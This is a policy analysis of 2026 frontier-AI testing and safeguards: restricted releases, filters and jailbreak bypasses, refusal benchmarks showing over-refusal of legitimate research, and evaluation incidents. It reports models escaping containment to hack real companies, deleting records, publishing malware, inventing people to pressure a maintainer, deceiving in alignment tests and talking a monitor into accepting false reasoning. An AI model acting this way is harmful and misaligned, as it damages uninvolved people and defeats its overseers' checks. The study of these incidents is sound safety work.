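In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any it had released. The company had no formal threshold for hacking, so it had no rule of its own to follow. It kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

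Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Far fewer of those flaws had been fixed.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, nearly all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
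| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Some of the 530 reported flaws went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Only 14% had been fixed by then, partly because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic was reporting flaws faster than maintainers were fixing them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

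Some of these repairs would have happened without Mythos Preview. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla's results are better evidence that the restricted model helped. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

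The restriction gave defenders a head start over attackers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. A mandate would therefore have changed little in this case, but it would be useful for making a less careful company impose the same restriction.

### One model in two versions

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join the programme. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it also wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, but it released one a week later.

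Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had no hacking filters. Anthropic reported that the filters affected fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to help spot attacks spread over many requests.

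The quick change of position shows that the developer decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It does not show that the safeguards were weak, since they may have been nearly finished on 2 June.

A capability test result also changed the treatment directly, by widening the filters. Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so Fable's filters covered most of biology and chemistry, which made it somewhat less useful to legitimate researchers.

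Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The company could comply only by turning both off for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's filters that let the model identify software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company.

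Fable was unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It came back with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, The Free Press Journal reported. But Anthropic had found that eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what the bypass had shown, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

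Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, but if it was right, the withdrawal closed one gap and denied attackers almost nothing. The Amazon researchers had tested the model's filter rather than its underlying ability, and nobody had decided in advance how much a filter could let through before the model had to be withdrawn. The government was also improvising with other companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

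### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's written policy requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". In September 2026 the company announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It planned a broad release but would at first give the strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had adopted much the same arrangement in June without a formal threshold, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's rule contributed.

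Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Testing changed the outcome more clearly here than in the other cases, because a planned release did not happen. But the tests measured what the model tended to do rather than what it could do, so a law requiring only capability tests would not have required them. The public had to wait only about a month for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

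### A warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government, and they are withholding their methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use.

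Restricting the two companies' models cannot remove this danger, because the weaknesses are mathematical and another laboratory could find them. The treatment is to replace the algorithms with newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

The replacement would have happened eventually. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had written that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms. The testing sped up the replacement by as much as several years for two companies and by an unknown amount for everyone else. Faster replacement will not protect encrypted data that attackers have already copied.

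Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a milder case in July, in which researchers using Mythos Preview seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. Because the weakness was found very early, no system in use was affected and nothing needed repair.

### How much time a positive result buys

A positive result on a hosted model gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get an equally capable model some other way. The gap between closed and open-weight models is a rough estimate of that time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by the best closed ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found for the research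 group Epoch AI that the gap for hacking alone was six to seven months. The last column below applies these gaps to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April.

| Estimate | Gap | When an open-weight equal to Mythos Preview would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days | Early July 2026 |
| Raschka: Amazon Ergo, general ability | 177 days | About the start of October 2026 |
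| Barry: GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months | October to early November 2026 |

The hacking estimate fits this case best, so the restricted release probably gained about half a year. Anthropic had expected slightly longer, predicting in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

The lead could shorten if a thief copied the parameters or a competitor trained its own model on the restricted model's answers, a practice called distillation that Fable's filters also try to block. The lead also depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards, because GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated company attack in the same month as Mythos Preview, though less often. Testing before release lengthens the lead by the time between the test and the release date.

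Raschka's figures also show a limit on what one country can do. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers would still have gained as much, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 84 days closer to the frontier than Ergo.

A half-year lead is not long for repairing software. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days before making a new flaw public, so the lead covers about two rounds of finding, reporting and fixing. Even a finished repair can be dangerous until users install it, because the fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

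The threat did grow at about the time these estimates suggest. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September and linked it partly to cheap, capable open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger of open models because of a rush of critical flaw disclosures in October. But the NCSC also said the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. Many of them may not have needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

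### Before and after an open release

A developer that gets a positive result before publishing a model's parameters can still use every response in the first table. It can offer the model only as a hosted service, wait while defenders make repairs, or train a new version without the most dangerous material. After publication it can do little except warn people.

A false negative is also permanent for an open-weight model, whereas the developer can shut off a hosted model once someone notices the mistake. Anthropic could turn Fable off on the day the government's order arrived. If Fable had been an open-weight model, every downloaded copy would have kept running despite the order, without the filters.

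Testing closed models can also help a government prepare for open-weight models from developers its laws do not cover. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, a hacking ability that appears in a closed model today will likely be in a downloadable model by the middle of next year.

### How well the safeguards hold

Before Fable's release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break its filters for rewards, and none found a universal jailbreak. A company working with Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests about hacking, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. However, the AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and aims to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that its monitoring catches them before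 many people can use them.

These safeguards are probably much better than the earlier ones that most participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty bypassing. But the tests count blocked requests, which are a substitute for the outcome that matters, as late-stage diagnoses were in the Galleri trial. Anterola and colleagues assumed that filters would cut the cybercrime added by a model like Mythos Preview by about 42%. Anthropic's results don't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

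One company's filters also do less to protect the public when other companies' models are less careful. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, found that some models freely gave out high-risk biological information while others refused harmless questions. If one model refuses a question, an attacker can ask another that will answer it. The paper proposes a common standard with three levels: a small set of topics that models refuse to discuss with general users, a second set for verified researchers, and everything else open to all. The team wrote 542 questions to test whether a model follows the standard. A regulator could use such a test to check whether a flagged model had been given the necessary safeguards.

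The evidence for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour is weaker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. Some of its claims were about what the models could do unnoticed, and others were about whether safeguards would stop them. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk had probably been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's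 monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Still, its conclusion matters for screening. If models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough, that safety will disappear as they improve, and capability tests are the way to find out when. The conclusion also gives little reason to think the treatment will be ready by then.

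Not everyone may recognise when a model has passed a threshold, either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much wider access to Anthropic's data, concluded in November that the July models may already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low.

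### Whether a warning is enough

A sceptic could argue that mandatory screening is premature. Filters let some harmful content through, nobody has measured how much harm they prevent, and the best ones do nothing about open-weight models. On this view, governments should pay for better safeguards before requiring tests.

This argument wrongly assumes that only the developer can respond. Early diagnosis of an untreatable cancer does little for the patient or anyone else, but early diagnosis of tuberculosis helps the patient's family even if the patient's own treatment fails. Similarly, in the cryptography case, no safeguard on the two companies' models would remove the weaknesses, but the warning was useful because other people could change their algorithms. Mythos Preview's partners could also repair their software while no company had adequate filters.

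A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time and would not have acted anyway. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). On 1 December, after two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice is sensible, but most of it would have been sensible a year earlier, so a general warning like this adds less than a list of specific flaws sent to the people who can fix them.

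A warning is less useful in biology. SecureBio argues that biological threats favour the attacker and spread by themselves, and that dangerous abilities will probably emerge gradually, without a clear threshold. Defenders cannot repair the human immune system in two weeks, and preparing vaccines and protective equipment for a whole population would usually take longer than the six months' warning that a positive result might give. The response to a positive biological test therefore has to consist mostly of filters and restricted access, whose effect on harm is the hardest to measure.

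Mandatory tests of hacking ability should not have to wait for a proven filter, because warnings about hacking have already led to repairs. Waiting is more reasonable in biology, although restricting access to a hosted model is easy enough to be worth trying without proof that it works. In either field, the law should specify before the test who would receive a warning and what they could do with it in about six months.

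Researchers could also measure whether warnings work. About 50 organisations got Mythos Preview in April, and about 150 more were due to get it from June. Anthropic did not choose them at random, but comparing successful attacks on the two groups between April and June would measure the value of early access better than any count of flaws found.

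## Harms and costs of testing, including false alarms

Filters, restricted access and delays limit how people who mean no harm can use AI models. Some tests in 2026 also damaged uninvolved companies. In the earlier formulas, these losses belong in R, the cost of a response, or T, the cost of a test. A screening committee would want them measured before approving a programme.

### Legitimate requests that safeguards block

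Safeguards added to a model that is really below the threshold burden its users without making anyone safer. Without confirmatory tests, nobody can count how often this happens. Researchers can still measure the burden by sending models legitimate requests and counting the refusals.

Marshall and colleagues put 144 harmless questions to 52 models as part of their biology benchmark. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented ones that hid a hazard, usually in the attached data. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how three models handled 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in an American college competition.

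| Legitimate requests | Share refused | Share of dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology questions | Under 2% by most models, 24% by the most cautious | 6% to 96% |
| Published biology research tasks | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |
| Cyber defence requests | 7% to 20% | Not tested |

Most of the refused biology questions were close to dangerous topics, so the refusals affect virologists more than botanists. Anthropic's best-protected models refused the most, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 24% and Opus 4.7 at 21%. But stronger safeguards don't have to block this many harmless questions. Google added precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3.1 Pro although it had judged the model to be below its critical threshold for weapons. When Marshall and colleagues retested that model in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of dangerous requests, up from 45.5% in their first test, and answered almost the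 same share of harmless ones, so a false alarm about a model like this would do fairly little harm.

The results for research tasks are more worrying, because nearly every combination of model and agent software refused legitimate tasks more often than disguised dangerous ones. Most refusals came from filters that seemed to react to the wording of a request. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only another 4%. The test was harsh, because the legitimate tasks were full of words such as "pathogen" and the experts had written the dangerous ones to avoid them. Wintermute and colleagues also accept that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the legitimate tasks. Even so, a filter that blocks antivenom research and lets through a disguised toxin does harm without providing the protection that would justify it.

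Counting refusals alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) scored 19 models using Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. Here it is the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A model that refuses at random scores 0, and one that refuses every risky prompt and no benign ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, though it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at catching risky prompts. The risky prompts described legitimate research, so refusing them was not always right.

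In the cyber defence competition, models refused 44% of requests to help make systems more secure and 34% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused students who said they were authorised more often (22%) than students who did not (12%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. These figures show how safeguards can fail defenders, but the models date from 2024, so current refusal rates may differ. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each request by its technical content and weighing what it would add to an attack against its value to defenders.

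Defenders can sometimes avoid the problem by running a model themselves. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model on its own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). CSIS reports that AI helped the company reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A hospital or small business without staff who can run a model would be limited to the requests that hosted services answer.

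Refusal rates do not measure the expense of running filters. Filters use computing power on every request, and someone has to review what they flag, so the developer pays for as long as the model is in use. Averages can also mislead. Fable's filters affected few sessions overall, but a working biologist would have run into them constantly. Delay also reduces safety, because most software makers could not use the restricted model that helped Mozilla repair Firefox.

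### Real abilities that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive in that the test correctly detects a dangerous capability, but the model would not have caused harm even without safeguards. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. A test that flagged the model for writing protocols would be correct, but a beginner with a good protocol still lacks materials, equipment and practical skill. The Active Site trial found no clear gain in finished laboratory work.

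Whether such a model is overdiagnosed depends on who would have used it. CSIS compares the resources an attacker needs to the rungs of a ladder, some of which the attacker already has. Restricting a model that adds a rung near the bottom prevents very little if the user has no laboratory, but it could prevent an attack by a trained group that lacks only that rung. A model can also be overdiagnosed because an equally capable one is free to download.

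Doctors estimate overdiagnosis by comparing screened and unscreened populations, as the neuroblastoma researchers did. In AI, the closest equivalent to an unscreened population is models with weak safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.1, one such model, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions in Marshall and colleagues' benchmark. If such models circulated for years without contributing to an attack, that would suggest heavy safeguards on similar models had been unnecessary.

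It would be weak evidence, though. The benchmark measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct, and the models with the weakest safeguards tend to be less capable. A few years without attacks could also be luck. If attacks occurred at random, once every 20 months on average, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing none for five years. The same comparison would give useful evidence much sooner for cybercrime.

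A more accurate test would not reduce overdiagnosis, so a regulator would have to raise the threshold, base it on a more realistic user, or choose a lighter response.

### Tests that broke into real systems

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards against hacking to measure its full ability. If the test environment then fails to contain the model, little else is there to stop it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the July break-in. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application on another cloud platform and took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company found no effect on its own customers' data but delayed its most advanced training runs.

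OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw models using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know what this implied, and evaluations resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. The choice of tasks also contributed, because models that could not solve a task honestly kept looking for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that models discussed with one another during the incident.

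The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations, and a later search found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests built by the security-testing company Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

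| Model | Damage reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a real company, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task |

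The same fault at Irregular affected Meta and Google. Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service and reportedly altered that company's internal systems, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. The name of a fictional company in the test overlapped with a real web domain, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined the systems were real, and that the incidents did no damage. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

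AISI deliberately gave its models internet access during testing so that they would have what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July. In the worst case, a model tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and some instructions wrongly led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed.

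Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten runs. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so the rate was about one in five. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. The set-ups were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that how testers arrange a test strongly affects how often break-ins occur.

A person who has a colonoscopy accepts the small risk of injury from it, but none of the companies that these models broke into had agreed to anything. The two that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

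### Whether a mandate would make this worse

A law would add tests mainly at companies that do not run them now, and those companies may have the least experience containing a model. More tests by less experienced testers would probably cause more accidents if nothing else changed.

But much about testing would probably change. AISI now requires a reason for giving a model internet access, is adding live monitoring, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has set conditions for outside testers who run unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking. A law could make precautions like these a condition of any required test. CSIS also wants Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and controlled biological facilities. A law could also require companies to disclose accidents, which could help other developers find similar faults. Anthropic began its search two days after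 OpenAI's announcement, and the fault it found at Irregular also affected two other developers.

Stopping the tests would not remove the danger, because OpenAI's models first got onto the internet without permission during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a "smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Developers need secure facilities to build such models, whether or not the law requires testing.

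The main drawback of tighter containment is that it makes tests less sensitive. A model without internet access cannot download the tools that a real attacker would use, so it may look less capable than it is. Testers could reduce this problem by copying those tools into a sealed network, at some expense.

In the earlier example of 40 models, with B at 10, testing is worthwhile until a test costs 63% as much as a response. The test itself costs 5%, which leaves up to 58% for expected damage to outsiders. If a response cost $10 million, that limit would be $5.8 million per model tested. The damage reported in 2026 was probably well below this when averaged over every model that companies tested. However, the worst plausible accident matters more than the average one, because a single escape into a hospital network could push the average above the limit.

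### When a pass gives false comfort

A reassuring test result can do harm if it makes developers, users or officials less careful, and there is good evidence that such results can be wrong for AI models. In a September assessment of its four incidents, Anthropic wrote that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In July it had described the first three as closer to operational failures than model failures. Anthropic now thinks that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that its targets were real, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. One of its new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

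A correct result can also go out of date. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks. GPT-5.5 refused 67% of dangerous biology requests at first and 52% in July, and Grok 4.20's refusal rate fell from 80% to 68%. By July, a certificate based on the first test would have overstated how safe both models were.

These cases do not show that anyone became less careful because a model passed. The closest is AISI's admission that, after judging open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. A better study would compare how much developers spent on monitoring after passes and after borderline results, or show customers the same model with and without an official pass and measure how much they checked it. Until then, regulators can limit the risk with little effort by putting an expiry date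 on each result and naming the dangers the test did not cover.

### Who pays to comply

Besides the cost of running a test, a developer must pay staff to prepare evidence and deal with testers, and may have to postpone a release. These costs affect large and small companies differently, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year, a new model would raise revenue by 10%, and testing delays its release by the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most tests.

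| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Revenue lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | $77,000 |
| $500 million | 1% | $3.8 million |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | $77 million |

The fixed cost of testing could bankrupt the smallest companies, while the largest would mostly worry about the delay. Developers could avoid some of the delay by testing while they prepared the rest of the release. Companies that already test would pay only for the law's added requirements. They might welcome a rule that costs them little and keeps new competitors out, so their support is not good evidence that the rule is cheap overall.

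Illinois exempts small developers from the main duties it imposes on AI developers. Such exemptions protect competition but leave any dangerous models these companies build unscreened. A government could instead keep the requirement and pay for the test, much as public laboratories test newborns. This would cost little if few small companies trained models above the compute limit. If many did, exempting them would leave many of those models unscreened.

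Sharing tests would lower developers' costs. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible, harder version of one cyber benchmark would require buying undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. If developers bought them separately, each would pay that amount, and together they would push up the price. But sharing also carries the risk that one fault will affect several developers, as it did when a fault at Irregular affected tests of three companies' models. A shared facility therefore needs independent inspection, which developers could also pay for jointly.

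### Moving to avoid the test

Opponents of a national mandate argue that developers would move to countries with looser rules or release their models there, just as Illinois couples went to Wisconsin to avoid the HIV test. If the law covers every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based, an AI company gains less by moving than those couples did. The European Union's rules work this way.

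A developer could still release a model late in the regulated market, or not at all, and people there would lose its benefits. It could also keep the model for its own staff, and a law that covered only public releases would not apply. Unreleased models can still do harm, since the 2026 break-ins all involved models under test, several of them unreleased.

Users can switch models more easily than companies can relocate. Anyone who finds a tested model too restrictive can download another, and no open-weight model in Marshall and colleagues' study refused more than 47% of dangerous requests. Suppose safeguards would prevent 42% of the cybercrime that a model adds, as Anterola and colleagues assumed for filters. If half of the criminals switched to an equally capable model without safeguards, the law would prevent only 21% of that added crime.

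Criminals who switch can at most cancel the law's benefit. But if enough legitimate customers leave, their money could help less careful developers catch up sooner, making the world more dangerous than it would have been without the law. That is a reason to keep false alarms rare and to give quick access to vetted researchers and defenders, who have the strongest reasons to leave.

Researchers could check how much avoidance happens by comparing release dates in the EU and elsewhere, before and after August 2025, when the EU began requiring tests that most other countries do not. Other European rules, such as those on privacy, also delay releases, but they already applied before 2025.

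## Whether testing programmes have the capacity and acceptance they need

Even a cheap and harmless test needs people to run it and developers who will submit to it. Four of the screening principles address these practical needs, calling for adequate facilities, a test that people accept, continuing case-finding, and someone who tracks the programme's errors.

### Money and staff

The US government tests models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain has AISI, and the European Commission has its AI Office.

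| | US centre | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, plus a loan worth $5 million a year | £66 million (about $88 million) | Not given |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, and others | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety |
| How it gets access to a model | Developers agree | Developers agree | By law, since August 2026 |

The American figures come from IFP, a Washington think tank, and from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British figures come from AISI itself, and the European ones from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European AI Office has 40 people working on safety and can demand access to a model, while the best-staffed body can only request it.

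If the forecast of 103 to 306 models above the EU's compute limit by the end of 2028 is right, each of those 40 officials would have about three to eight models to oversee. The EU code lightens this work by having developers and outside evaluators do the testing, while the office mainly checks it. But the think tank Pour Demain found even the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisors by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office did start promptly, sending its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

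IFP estimates that the US centre needs $26 million a year to run basic tests on new American and foreign models, and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. IFP also calculates that matching Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget would take $850 million, but this comparison is of little use because a larger country does not have more models to test.

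The $84 million may still be too low. IFP assumes that tests, once built, can run for many years without major updates, but Zero Energy took five months to build and stayed hard for much less time than AISI expected. IFP's formula also leaves less than $6 million for computing. AISI has warned that cheap cyber tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

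Increasing the centre's funding has support on the American right as well as the left. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 budget year, a House bill would authorise $20 million, and the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* urges Congress to provide more. But other agencies have been shrinking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for the classified hacking tests, has lost a third of its staff under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

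### Days for work that takes weeks

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days to test a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

| Time available before release | Time the work takes |
|---|---|
| Some outside testers: days | Most tests, as the EU code suggests: at least 20 business days |
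| METR, for Claude Mythos 5.1: 10 business days | Active Site's laboratory work: 8 weeks |
| US government, under the executive order: up to 30 days | Building Zero Energy: 5 months |

Running a finished test can be quick. GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy in about five hours, and AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. Elicitation and checking take longer. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. A tester with three days can produce a score but has little time to check whether it is wrong.

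A law that guaranteed 20 business days would therefore help only if it also guaranteed enough use of the model, because three weeks on a shared connection with a low limit might be less useful than three days without a limit.

### Who chooses the tester, and who pays

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies let outsiders test their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why test periods are short and access is limited. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report also depended on the company, which supplied the evidence and could have vetoed publication.

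Testers can also be biased towards alarm. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht points out that many testing organisations share funders with the policy groups that campaign for more testing. A frightening result also attracts attention, and may help the developer by making its model look powerful. Leicht suggests that testers stay out of policy debates and that bodies with no stake in the industry commission their work.

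Government testers avoid both kinds of funding but answer to politicians. In April the White House removed the US centre's new director after four days, and the next one resigned within months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The second view is plausible, because the centre had little authority when it was further from the White House. It seems to have tested Claude Fable 5 a few days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

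Secrecy is the more serious problem for quality. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking for publication to resume where possible. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government's framework for voluntary testing, finalised in August, was still unpublished in September. There are good reasons to keep attack methods secret, but outsiders need to know which models the centre cleared to notice when a cleared model later causes harm.

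The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises another part of the American scheme, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of developers' money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. The proposal would therefore protect the assessment from developers better than from a government that wanted a particular answer. The paper also recommends publishing criteria for the "trusted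 partners" who get early access.

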